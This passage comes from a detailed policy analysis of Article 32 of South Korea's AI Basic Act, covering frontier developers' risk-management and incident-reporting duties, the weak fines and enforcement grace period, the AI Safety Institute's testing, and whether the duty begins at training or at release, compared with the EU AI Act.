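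The 15-day deadline for the final report is harder to defend. The developer could probably find the cause in that time, because the fault began with a particular update, but it would have more trouble establishing the scale of the harm. If the model had answered 400,000 questions about liquid medicines before the developer withdrew the update, about 1,000 answers would have been wrong. Many would have gone to users of other companies' apps, whom the developer may be unable to contact. It could report the number of wrong answers by 27 March, but not how many people had taken a wrong dose.

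BSA proposes that companies submit the final report "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. That would give a company with bad news a reason to prolong its analysis. MSIT could instead keep the 15-day deadline, accept an incomplete report and set a date for the rest. The EU's rules on high-risk AI already let a provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

The requirement to remove the remaining risk also needs softer wording. An update might reduce the error rate from one in 400 to one in ten million, but no developer can promise that a language model will never again misstate a dose. Read strictly, the draft would require developers to eliminate the remaining risk for the final report, although the guidelines set no acceptable level of risk and do not require any model to be free of risk before release.

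BSA also worries that a developer might be held responsible for an incident it could not have known about. The 24 hours start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so the developer in this example has no duty on Wednesday, when only the app's maker knows about the child. But the app's maker has no duty either, and BSA's account of the draft mentions no requirement for deployers to pass on what they learn. If the app's maker had not complained, the fault could have continued for weeks. A short rule requiring deployers to notify the developer of serious harm would take deployers little effort and would do more for safety than changing the deadlines.

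Like the draft's counting rule, the reporting rule may exceed the minister's powers, because Article 32 does not mention reporting individual incidents. BSA calls the rule an additional obligation. MSIT would probably argue, plausibly, that telling the ministry is part of responding to an incident. The Assembly could remove the doubt by writing the duty to report into the Act.

### What the duty leaves out

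A company does not have to publish its submissions. But operators of high-impact AI must, according to Baker Botts, post the main points of their risk management, explanation and user-protection plans on their websites, along with a contact for the person responsible, though they may withhold trade secrets. A firm that sells hiring software therefore has to publish an outline of its safety plan, while the developer of a model trained with several times 10^26 FLOP does not. New York, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

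The duty also does not include an external audit. Under the guidelines, assessors are independent only of other departments in the same company, and the company decides whether its incident team uses outside experts. Article 30 of the Act lets the minister support companies that have their AI verified or certified, but a summary published by the legal directory Chambers and Partners describes verification and certification as voluntary. Unless MSIT opens an investigation, it therefore depends largely on a company's own account of its risks.

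A company also doesn't need approval before release. No article heading in the official English version of the Act (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026) concerns licensing or prior approval of AI. Article 33 provides for confirmation of high-impact status, but a company only learns from this which rules apply. Under the guidelines' timetable, a developer could conclude in March that its model was covered, release it in April and submit its first results in May. Eichen describes no step in the process at which the ministry accepts or rejects a submission.

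Under Article 40, if an investigation finds that a company has violated the law, the minister can order it to halt or correct the violation. A dangerous model is not in itself a violation. For example, a developer might discover halfway through training that its model can help design a pathogen. It records the risk, plans safeguards, obtains the chief executive's approval and submits an update within a month, while training continues. Even if the duty already applies during training, which depends on the meaning of "lifecycle", the company appears to have done everything the guidelines require.

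To stop the training, MSIT would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to count as mitigation under Article 32(1), so continuing to train the model was a violation. The argument has some basis, because the Act requires companies to reduce risks as well as document them. But the Act does not define adequate mitigation or mention halting a training run, so the ministry would be relying on a general power to impose a drastic measure.

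## Investigation, fines and the review of the law

Before MSIT can fine a company for breaching Article 32, it has to investigate, find a violation and order the company to correct it. Only a company that ignores the order faces a fine, of at most 30 million won (about $20,000). MSIT has put off most investigations until at least January 2027.

### From suspicion to a corrective order

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in Korea. It decides that the model poses no widespread risk, so it submits nothing to MSIT.

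The minister can open an investigation after learning of or suspecting a violation, or after receiving a report or complaint, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). Because suspicion is enough, an outside estimate of a model's training compute, like those Epoch AI publishes, could be a starting point. Public complaints are less likely to help, because users can see that a fake video has no label but not whether a developer has assessed its model for dangerous abilities. The people who know that work for the developer, and the Act has no article protecting employees who report their employer, so they would have to rely on Korea's general whistleblower law.

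Article 40 lets the minister demand data and send officials to a company's premises to examine its records. For the safety duties, MSIT would want hardware logs to establish the compute total, and the developer's reasoning on the technology and risk conditions. If the developer has no office in Korea, MSIT has no premises there to inspect and depends on written demands to the company or its domestic agent.

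The developer could also refuse to hand anything over. Law firms do not list refusal among the grounds for a fine, so MSIT might have to make its case from public evidence and the missing submission. The missing submission would not be conclusive, because Article 32(2) sets no deadline and the three-month period appears only in the non-binding guidelines. The developer could say that it is still preparing its results, though this would be less convincing once the system had been on the market for a year. A deadline in the final Notice would remove that excuse.

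If MSIT finds a violation, the minister can order the developer to stop or correct it. MSIT can easily write an order to submit the missing results and check whether the developer has obeyed. An order to reduce a particular risk further would be much harder to defend, since no rule defines how much mitigation is enough. The developer can challenge either order in an administrative court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

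### The fine

The law firms Bae, Kim & Lee and Shin & Kim both report that Article 43(1) sets a maximum fine of 30 million won and lists three grounds for it. A breach of Article 32 is not one of those grounds.

| Failure | Can MSIT fine the company at once? |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | Yes |
| Not appointing a domestic agent (Article 36) | Yes |
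| Not managing risks, not preparing for incidents or not submitting results (Article 32) | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| Not managing the risks of high-impact AI (Article 34) | No, only if the company ignores an order |

MSIT can fine a company immediately for failing to disclose that its chatbot is AI, but not for failing to check whether the model behind the chatbot can help someone make a weapon. The Act's criminal penalties, in Article 42, do not cover that failure either, because they apply to people who leak secrets they learned through official duties.

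There is a reasonable case for ordering a company to comply before fining it. The technology and risk conditions and the word "mitigate" are vague, so a company may break the rule in good faith. With an order, MSIT can explain exactly what it thinks the company did wrong before any penalty applies. Companies do not need that warning for the Article 31 notice, because the task is simple and it is clear whether they have done it.

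The size of the fine is harder to justify. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation. At the $2 an hour per H100 chip used earlier, Korea's maximum fine would pay for about six minutes of Model M's 100,000-chip cluster, so a developer could ignore an inconvenient order and treat the fine as a trivial cost.

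MSIT could presumably issue a second order and fine the company again, but the Act has no daily penalty that accumulates until the company complies. If the company objects to the fine within 60 days, a court decides the matter.

In practice, MSIT's main leverage over a large developer is probably publicity. An official finding that a company had ignored its safety duty would worry customers, especially banks and government agencies, and foreign regulators would notice it. That only works if MSIT publishes its findings, and a company that sells little in Korea may not care much.

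### The grace period

The grace period began as a delay to fines and grew to cover investigations as well. Industry's main worry in 2025 was Article 40. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and that the government might ease the rule by decree. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October 2025, Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, urged the government to relax the provisions on investigations and fines. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that the ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Business Daily reported. Two weeks later, the formal draft of the Decree came with a plan to delay fines.

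By the time the Act took effect, the delay had widened. The International Trade Administration describes a period of at least a year in which MSIT will generally defer investigations and fines. Shin & Kim add that corrective orders are also on hold. Every stage of enforcing Article 32 is therefore suspended, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

That exception suits the Act's other duties better than it suits Article 32, which is supposed to make companies look for risks before anyone is hurt. If a covered model contributed to a death in 2026, MSIT could ask whether its developer had managed the risk, but it would leave alone a developer that had done no risk assessment if nothing had gone wrong.

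The grace period does not postpone the duty, so a company with covered AI that has done nothing to comply is already in breach. If it has still done nothing when the period ends, MSIT can investigate the ongoing violation without relying on conduct from 2026.

The delay could end as early as 22 January 2027. As of early December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have announced whether it will extend the delay. It could easily do so, because the delay is its own policy and it promised "at least" a year. Whatever MSIT announces, enforcement of Article 32 seems likely to be delayed further in practice. The Notice is unfinished and the government said in January that no existing model was covered, so MSIT would be enforcing a duty without binding instructions against companies it has not identified. MSIT could sensibly start with the transparency rules, which are further along and apply to many more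 companies.

### What the AI Safety Institute can test

MSIT would need technical help to judge whether a model is as safe as its developer claims. The AI Safety Institute, which ITIF wants to evaluate AI after deployment, is the obvious source. Article 12 of the Act gives the institute a legal basis, though it opened earlier, on 27 November 2024. Some translations call it the AI Safety Research Institute.

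The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, described its first two years to ZDNet Korea in November 2026. The institute has evaluated the safety of models in the government's national foundation model project, and it helped evaluate AI at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed it. It has also worked with a research institute in Singapore to study how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using outside services. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that the institute also tests recent Korean and foreign models for abilities that could threaten cybersecurity or national security, and for how they act when working autonomously.

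Kim stresses two problems with testing. First, a model can do well on a safety test in English and worse on the same test in Korean, so results from abroad do not show whether it is safe for Korean users. This matters for Article 32 because foreign developers will probably want to submit tests they have already run at home. Second, a list of questions is not enough to test an agent. The institute has to watch it work through a whole task in a simulated environment, such as finding a weakness in a network and using it to reach a target. These tests take longer and have to be repeated, so they use a lot of compute.

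Getting access to models is a bigger obstacle for the institute than finding methods to evaluate them. Kim says that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that Korea will have to secure access through diplomacy and legislation. The institute can examine a model already on sale, much as any customer could, but it has no assured way to examine one before release, when a warning would be most useful. It also cannot approve or stop a release. Kim describes its role as supplying evidence that companies and the government can use to decide.

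The institute also wants to do more after release. It plans to open a portal, possibly in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. On 12 November, MSIT and the institute recruited 80 volunteers to look for errors and risks, which the institute will verify and share with the companies concerned. If the institute passes serious cases to MSIT, the ministry could gain grounds for investigation that it would otherwise lack.

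A lack of money may limit all of this. 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports the ministry's 2027 budget figures, which Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained. Out of 9.43 trillion won, MSIT plans to spend 6.15 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion (about $19 million) on safety and trust. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024 and will be 224 to 1 if the Assembly passes the budget as proposed.

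Lee's ratio overstates the neglect somewhat, because one 3.85 trillion won server purchase accounts for most of the larger sum and the safety budget is due to grow by 36 per cent. But the 27.4 billion won for safety must cover safety evaluation, red-teaming, deepfakes and ethics work, and a developer may spend several times as much on one training run.

### Too weak or too early

Before the Act took effect, civil society groups complained that it hardly regulated anything. Article 32 supports their complaint, because the fine is small and indirect and companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, said at a seminar on 16 November that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation for victims, ZDNet Korea reported. Jeong wants lawmakers to work out how existing liability law and insurance would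 apply when AI causes harm, and companies to keep records from which investigators can reconstruct an accident.

The government answers that it regulates as little as necessary and can still step in when harm is serious. In September 2026 Bae argued for developing AI responsibly rather than slowing down, according to Seoul Shinmun, while the ministry worked on clearer guidelines for high-impact AI. The government's answer does not address Article 32, which exists because some harms from frontier models might be too large to deal with afterwards.

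Companies and their allies make nearly the opposite complaint. In a report, ITIF blames the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" for constraining innovation. In the Korean edition, it argues that compute thresholds and similar reporting duties add paperwork without making companies more accountable, which is its broader case against using compute as a criterion. Start-ups fear that an investigation would take up staff they cannot spare.

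The government has given industry more than it has given the civic groups. Industry got the grace period, a help desk and more than 70 consultations on the draft Decree. In November 2026, the presidential council on AI strategy also adopted a rule for future legislation. According to 김's summary, where regulation affects companies, the government should clarify existing standards before it adds new duties.

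The start-ups' fear is understandable but has almost nothing to do with Article 32, because a request for documents is unlikely to cripple a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP. The leading developers already assess frontier risks for the EU and California, so Korea's duty mostly adds a wider list of risks and another set of reports. Industry has a stronger argument that binding rules would come too early, since nobody can plan sensibly around definitions that the ministry is still reconsidering. That is a reason to finish the rules quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping the penalty at $20,000.

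Jeong wants more protection for victims but shares some of industry's caution, and told the seminar that lawmakers should assess the social and economic effects of a new rule before they pass it. Such an assessment would be difficult for Article 32 because neither MSIT nor anyone else has enforced it. The grace period protects companies, but it also means the ministry will learn little about how the duty works before it decides how to change it.

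### What the review could change

MSIT launched a working group in March 2026 to improve the Act, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. The ministry said earlier consultations had raised points that needed more discussion or an amendment. BSA (2026), which has a seat in the group, says the group should consider whether to keep the compute threshold, whether the duty applies to models or systems, and who is responsible for meeting it.

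The difficulty of each change depends on whether the rule is in the Act or the Decree. The government can change the figure of 10^26 FLOP, or the technology and risk conditions, by amending the Decree without a vote in the Assembly. Moving the duty from "systems" to "models", or dividing it between developers and the companies that modify their models, would need an amendment to the Act to be secure. A larger fine, or one that applies directly to a breach of Article 32, would also need an amendment to the Act. The group has been drafting articles since September.

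The Assembly is willing to amend the Act when the subject is uncontroversial. After the changes that began to apply in January, it passed another amendment in October 2026. 이 reports that this amendment requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a government platform. Anything the working group proposes for Article 32 will face more opposition.

It will also have to compete with other AI bills for lawmakers' attention. By 19 October 2026, lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous Assembly. The presidential council adopted its legislative rules partly to bring order to these bills. The rules favour amending the AI Basic Act over passing separate laws, so a Korean counterpart to California's frontier AI statute is unlikely, and changes to the duties of frontier developers will probably go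 through Article 32. The rules also make clearer definitions more likely than heavier duties. The council allowed for stricter regulation in one case, saying the government will legislate quickly where misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle.

In its national AI action plan, the council calls for a clear division of duties along the supply chain. In the example of companies A and B, this could give A some responsibility for the base model that B fine-tunes past the threshold. A new task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has until June 2027 to identify ten additions to the plan, and the safety of frontier models would be a natural subject for some of them.

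BSA asks MSIT to hold the 2026 draft Notice until the working group has finished and the resulting amendments are settled, and then to consult again on a revised text. Otherwise, it argues, companies would build procedures for rules that may soon change, and the Notice would prejudge questions the group should decide.

The second point is persuasive for the draft's provisions on substantial modification and on counting compute. It is weaker for incident reports. Whatever the group decides about thresholds, a company will need some deadline for telling MSIT about a serious accident, even if the proposed 24 hours is too short. BSA's timetable also has no end date. If the Assembly took two years over the amendments, Article 32 would have no binding instructions during that time. MSIT could instead finalise the reporting rules, with narrower definitions, and keep the provisions on scope in draft.

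The government also plans to complete a national AI safety plan in December 2026. A council of about 25 people from ministries, research bodies, Korean and foreign AI companies and industry groups has been advising on it since October, according to *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026). The draft strategies are to build a national system for managing AI safety, improve the country's ability to deal with the most advanced AI, and make AI safer in daily life. Lee Jin-su, the MSIT official responsible for AI policy, said the country now needs a stronger national response to the risks of advanced AI.

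The plan could affect how the Article 32 duty works by deciding who reads the companies' submissions and whether the AI Safety Institute checks them. It cannot amend the article, which the ministry's announcement did not mention. Article 32 does not require outside testing, so the government will need voluntary agreements with the developers, most of them American, or another amendment to the Act if it wants the institute to test models before release.

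## When the Korean duty begins in the life of a model

Neither the Act nor the Decree specifies when in a model's life Article 32 begins to apply. It is fairly clear that a company has no duty until the model's training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, and that it has one when it offers covered AI in Korea. In between, the company may spend months finishing the training and using the model internally. It is unclear whether it must manage the model's risks and submit results to MSIT during that time.

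The law can be read in two ways on when the duty begins. Under the training reading, it begins as soon as the model's cumulative compute passes the threshold. Under the provision reading, it begins only once the developer has also provided the model to someone outside its organization, usually at release. Both readings give the same date if a model crosses the threshold after release, as could happen if a developer released a model trained with 9.5 x 10^25 FLOP and later brought the total to 1.01 x 10^26 by fine-tuning it.

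The provision reading is more likely to prevail in practice, mainly because of how the Act defines a developer and limits its reach abroad. But Article 32 itself better supports the training reading, and a Korean company that already sells AI cannot safely rule that reading out.

### The wording of the Act and the Decree

The phrase "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" in Article 32 seems to mean that the duty begins early in a model's life. MSIT's guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators defines the lifecycle as running from development through deployment and operation to disposal. That guideline covers a different set of duties, but it defines "risk" in the same Korean words as the 2026 draft Notice, so MSIT probably means the same thing by "lifecycle" in both. BSA also takes the phrase to include development and training.

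However, a duty can cover the training stage without beginning at that stage. Article 34 applies when a company provides high-impact AI, but in its notice on that article, MSIT expects the company to follow its risk plan at every stage of the lifecycle. According to Eichen, the developer must identify risks that arise in design, data collection and training. Similarly, under the 2026 draft Notice, the duty of company B, the modifier in the earlier example, covers base training that ended before B had the model. The lifecycle phrase therefore indicates which risks a company must examine, but not when it must start.

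The duty cannot begin in the earliest stages of a model's life, because planned operations do not count toward the compute threshold. BSA's Korean text refers to the cumulative compute *sayongdoen* ("used") in training, which is a past form. The Korean act has no rule like the one in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that influenced Article 32, which would have required developers to take precautions before they began to train a covered model.

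The Decree's technology condition suggests a later start, because it refers to AI that a company has "constructed and operated". When Model M passes 10^26 FLOP on day 29, it is about a third of the way through its 90-day run and nobody is using it. But a developer can operate a model without providing it to others, for example when its engineers use it to write code. On a strict view, the phrase would therefore start the duty at first internal use, which doesn't fully match either reading. The Korean text also joins the two words with a dot (*guchuk·unyeong*), which can mean "and" or "or". If it means "or" here, construction alone is enough.

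The best argument for the provision reading is the Act's definition of a developer, which covers only a company that "develops and provides" AI. A laboratory that has never offered AI to anyone is not a developer, however much compute it uses. The argument is weaker for a company that sells one chatbot while it trains the next, because that company is already an AI business operator. Article 32 applies to any "AI system" above the threshold, with no stated requirement that the company provide that particular system. An established developer would then have the duty on day 29, while a new laboratory with an identical cluster would not. This odd result is a reason to think that "provides" refers to the model in question.

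The Act also defines the people it protects in relation to an AI product or service. A "user" is someone who receives the product or service, and an "impacted person" is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights it significantly affects. The Act has no term for someone harmed by a model that its developer has not yet offered to anyone.

The neighbouring articles support the reading that the duty begins at training. In the Korean text quoted in MSIT's guideline, Article 31 applies when a company intends to provide a product or service, and Article 34 applies when it provides one. Article 35 calls for an assessment before a company provides a product or service that uses high-impact AI, according to MSIT's guideline on impact assessment. Article 32 has no such condition. Lawyers usually assume that when a legislature includes a condition in several articles and omits it from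 another, the omission is deliberate. That assumption is weaker than usual here, because the Assembly passed the Act in a hurry and expected to amend it later.

The word "system" does not settle when the duty begins either. According to MSIT's guideline, an AI system can adapt to data that developers or users enter before or after deployment, so a system can exist before release. If MSIT applied the duty to models instead, as BSA asks, there would be some support for reading the duty as beginning during training, because a developer has a model before it builds any application around it.

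Article 4 makes most of this argument unnecessary for foreign companies, because a training run in Texas ordinarily affects neither the Korean market nor users in Korea until the developer offers the model there. Starting the duty at training would therefore matter mainly for companies that train in Korea, and nearly all the companies that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run are foreign. It would also burden Korean developers more than their American competitors, which MSIT has little reason to want because it is paying for domestic foundation models.

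A Korean court would probably also favor the narrower reading. The Supreme Court has long held that courts must interpret the rules behind burdensome administrative measures strictly and must not stretch them to a company's disadvantage. If MSIT ordered a developer to assess the risks of an unreleased model, the developer could cite this principle to argue against the wider of the two plausible readings.

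### MSIT's documents and the commentary

MSIT's drafts have moved towards covering earlier stages of a model's life. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the 2025 draft Notice defined a risk as the possibility that the *use* of an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and it counted only technically foreseeable cases. The 2026 draft Notice defines risk across the whole lifecycle, so the theft of a model's weights before release could plausibly count. Under the 2025 definition, a company could say that nobody was using the system yet.

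The draft's rule on substantial modification describes a change in the AI's status, which can happen on a developer's own servers, and BSA's account of the rule does not mention release. But whoever modifies the AI must still be an AI business operator, so the question of what they must provide to count as one still applies.

Under both the safety guidelines and the 2025 draft Notice, as Baker Botts summarises it, the three months for the first submission run from when a company establishes that its AI is covered. This can happen during training, and neither document ties the submission to release. Digital Policy Alert, an outside source, classifies the guidelines as a design requirement for companies that develop machine learning and AI.

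The guidelines may contain a more direct answer. Bae, Kim & Lee note that the September 2025 draft specified when a company should assess its cumulative compute, but their summary does not give the time. A rule that a company must check its total during training would strongly support the training reading, while a rule that it must check before release would favour the provision reading. Either would be non-binding guidance about counting, and a company could argue that it does not determine when the duty begins.

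MSIT does not appear to have said publicly that a training run can trigger the duty. In January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", Jie reported. The obvious reference point for frontier models is the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies promised to assess risks across the lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The lifecycle phrase may come from these commitments, but they were voluntary and left companies some discretion about the training stage.

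The International Trade Administration describes an exception to the grace period for cases of serious social harm. This exception is based on the assumption that AI is already in use. A model in training could cause such harm, but the ministry is much more likely to learn of the harm after the model is released.

There is little Korean legal commentary on this point. The clearest statement comes from the law firm Shin & Kim, which wrote in February 2026 that the rules apply when an operator provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI ("high-performance AI" is the firm's term for covered AI). That supports the reading that the duty begins when the AI is provided. However, the statement is one line in a summary of who must comply, when and how, covering all three tracks at once, and the firm does not discuss how the wording of Article 32 differs from that of the neighbouring articles.

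Other summaries keep that difference. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* refers to businesses "offering" generative AI but to operators whose systems "exceed" the compute threshold. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* mentions provision for high-impact AI but not for Article 32. ITIF describes the article as triggering oversight for systems "trained above a compute threshold". None of them argues that the duty begins at training, and they may just be following the Act's wording. In the commentary as a whole, lawyers who consider timing assume the duty begins at provision, while the rest repeat the compute condition.

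### Model M from planning to withdrawal

Suppose a developer starts training Model M on 1 March 2027. The model passes 10^26 FLOP on 29 March and finishes training on 29 May, having used 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP. The developer uses it internally over the summer, releases it in Korea on 1 September, fine-tunes it in December and withdraws it in 2029. The developer is a Korean company that already sells an older chatbot, and these facts give the strongest case for reading the duty as applying during training. M meets the risk condition throughout, and the developer uses the most advanced technology.

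| Stage | Owed on the training reading | Owed on the provision reading | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, to 28 February | Nothing | Nothing | High |
| Training, 1 to 28 March | Nothing | Nothing | High |
| Training, 29 March to 29 May | Risk management and an incident system; results to MSIT | Nothing | Low: the readings conflict |
| Internal use, June to August | The same duties | Nothing | Low, though "operated" now fits better |
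| Release, 1 September | The same duties | Risk management and an incident system; results to MSIT | High that the duty applies |
| Fine-tuning, December | Updated results to MSIT if risk rises | The same | High on the duty; the one-month deadline is non-binding |
| Withdrawal, 2029 | Management of the remaining risks | The same, until the developer has wound the service down | Moderate |

*Planning.* The developer knows from its budget that M will pass the threshold, but the Act has no rule for runs that a company expects to pass it. Some risks are cheapest to reduce at this stage. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could leave certain virology papers out of the training data. If it first considers the question on 29 March, it may have to restart the run and discard 29 days of work, which would cost about $139 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The lifecycle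 phrase then requires it to assess a choice that it can no longer reverse cheaply.

*Training before the threshold.* At the end of day 28, M has used about 9.7 x 10^25 FLOP. If the developer stops there for good, the model never becomes covered AI. The date of crossing depends on the counting rules. If the developer first generated synthetic data with 4 x 10^24 FLOP and has to count it, M crosses a day earlier. A company may also learn only later which computation contributed too little to performance to count. On the training reading, the developer could therefore sometimes identify the date the duty started only in hindsight. This is a practical objection to the reading, although it makes little difference for a run that will end at three times the threshold.

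If the training reading is right and the developer determines on 29 March that M is covered, it should submit its first results by 29 June under the guidelines, about two months before release. A developer that follows the provision reading and makes the determination on 1 September has until 1 December, three months after release. Depending on the reading, MSIT could therefore learn about a dangerous ability before the public has the model or only after people have used it for three months.

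No separate duty begins when training ends on 29 May, but the developer can now test the finished model. If the duty already applies, the guidelines' quarterly update falls due a month later. It also becomes hard to dispute that the model has been "constructed", the term used in the Decree.

Once the developer's employees rely on M for their work, the developer is operating it and can no longer rely on the Decree's wording. Its remaining defence is that it has not provided M to anyone. The guidelines' exclusion for internal testing covers only deployers, so it does not settle whether a developer in the same position has the safety duty.

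Once M is released on 1 September, the developer must give MSIT its results under both readings. If MSIT finalises the 2026 draft Notice, the developer must also report incidents within 24 hours. A developer can provide a model before launching it publicly. If it let ten Korean banks try M in July, it provided the model then. Access for outside safety testers under contract is harder to classify, because they receive the model but not as customers.

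On the ordinary view of Article 4, an American developer with the same schedule would have no duties under Article 32 until September. If it launched in the United States on 1 September and in Korea on 1 December, its duty would probably begin in December. A Korean company that released M only abroad would be in a different position, because it would be providing AI and acting within Korea.

Later fine-tuning can only add to M's total training compute, so it never takes M below the threshold. The developer must assess the effects of the fine-tuning and send MSIT new results if it increases risk. The duty could stop applying to M only if the technology condition can lapse, which the Decree leaves open.

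MSIT's definition of the lifecycle includes disposal, so the developer should deal with the risks of withdrawing M, such as unauthorised copies of the weights. The Act does not state when the duty ends. If the developer deletes M, there is no system left to manage. If it keeps M for its own research, M is in the same position as in the summer of 2027, and the two readings conflict again.

### A model that never leaves its developer

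On the provision reading, a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it internally every day and never come under Article 32. It would not have to submit results or incident reports to MSIT, even if the model ran much of the company's research.

The company could also sell some of M's abilities without releasing it, by distilling M into a small model and offering only that model in Korea. If MSIT adopts the narrow counting rule for distillation, Article 32 would apply to the company for neither model, because it has not provided M and the small model is below the threshold. The training reading would at least cover M. A company that used M to screen loan applications from the public would find it harder to avoid Article 32, since it would be offering a service based on M even though no customer had direct access to M.

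Bae, Kim & Lee report that MSIT's draft transparency guidelines exempt companies from giving notice or labeling output when they use a system only for internal business. Neither their summary of the safety guidelines nor Eichen's mentions a similar exception. The safety duty may therefore cover internal use, since MSIT could have written the same exemption into the safety guidelines. It is just as plausible that their drafters never considered a model that stays inside its developer, since the labeling exception addresses a different problem.

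The gap would matter most if an unreleased model caused harm outside the company. Suppose an American developer mistakenly connects a test of M's hacking abilities to the internet, and M breaks into a Seoul hospital's records. The hospital has not received an AI product or service from the developer, so it is not a "user". MSIT would have to argue that the break-in affected the Korean market, and then show that the company counted as M's developer even though it had not yet provided M. A case under Korea's criminal or data protection laws would be more promising than one under Article 32.

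MSIT could reduce the problem without choosing between the readings. Article 32(3) lets the minister regulate how companies submit their results, so the final Notice could require the first submission before release. The ministry would then get earlier information about every model a company intends to sell in Korea. This would not help with models that stay internal. To cover those, the Assembly would have to state in the Act that the duty applies to training or internal use.

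### Models trained before January 2026

Models trained before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 do not seem to be exempt. Article 32 refers to training compute without limiting it to compute used after that date, and its duties are continuing. Korean constitutional law generally bars legislatures from attaching new burdens to events that are already over, but it usually allows new rules for ongoing situations. A company that trained a model in 2025 and still sells it in Korea is in an ongoing situation, so it must manage the model's risks now, although it can't have broken Article 32 during the training.

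The government's belief in January that no existing model met the criteria fits this view. Every model that existed when the Act took effect had been at least partly trained before that date. If earlier training exempted a model, officials could have given that reason instead of saying that no model met the criteria. This is only modest evidence, since they were answering a question about coverage, not about the transition to the new law.

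Korean statutes usually put transitional rules in their addenda, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists three sets for the Act, dated January 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. Neither Eichen nor Baker Botts mentions a special rule for older models. If there is none, the guidelines would have given a company that determined on 22 January 2026 that its existing model was covered until 22 April to submit its first results.

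On the provision reading, the duty covers only models still on offer on or after 22 January. The training reading could in theory also cover a model that its developer has retired but kept in storage, though the Decree's word "operated" gives a sensible basis for excluding it. Compute used before and after 22 January is added together. If a company trained a model to just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2025 and fine-tuned it past the threshold in 2026 while already selling it, the duty begins during the fine-tuning.

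The developer of an older model may have kept no record of why it chose its data or what early tests found, because no Korean rule required one. It can test the finished model and fix the problems it finds, but it can only reconstruct the risk management for the earlier stages. It would help if MSIT said in the final Notice how much reconstruction it expects, since the quarterly assessments in the guidelines are designed for companies that have kept records from the start.

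## When the European Union's duties begin

South Korea's law does not specify when a developer's duties start, and the EU's AI Act specifies this only in part. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, so notice is normally due around the start of training. The Commission also holds that the duty to manage the model's risks begins with the training run. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, which means making them available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, so lawyers disagree about whether the risk duties bind a developer before release.

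### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Unlike MSIT, the Commission can also designate a model below that figure, using criteria such as its number of business users, so a distilled model can be subject to the duties even if its own training used little compute.

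The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video, but they exclude models that can only do a narrow set of tasks. The weather-forecasting system in the earlier example is therefore outside these rules even at 2 x 10^26 FLOP, and no argument about its risk is needed to exclude it.

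When a provider notifies the European Commission about a model, Article 52(2) lets it argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. For example, a company that trains a chatbot with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use 50 times as much could argue that its model is far from the most advanced. The Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" rises as the technology improves. Model M, at 31 times the threshold, would have little chance of succeeding with this argument.

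The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A developer that adds filters to a dangerous model has started to perform its duty, which still applies. The Korean Decree leaves open whether safeguards can exempt a model. An EU provider also remains under the duties while the Commission considers its arguments for exemption, and the duties end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts those arguments. In Korea, a company can decide for itself that its model is harmless and tell no one.

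Failing to notify the Commission does not delay a provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the Commission finds out a year later. The Commission can also designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

### Notice before the threshold

Article 52(1) requires notification within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to a recital, the second part is there because developers allocate computing resources in advance and so know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. The two weeks begin if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. A provider with a lower estimate has to monitor its compute use in case the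 total grows.

The notice is short. It contains the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. The Commission allows the estimate the error margin mentioned earlier. When the developer files the notice, it has no finished model to describe.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

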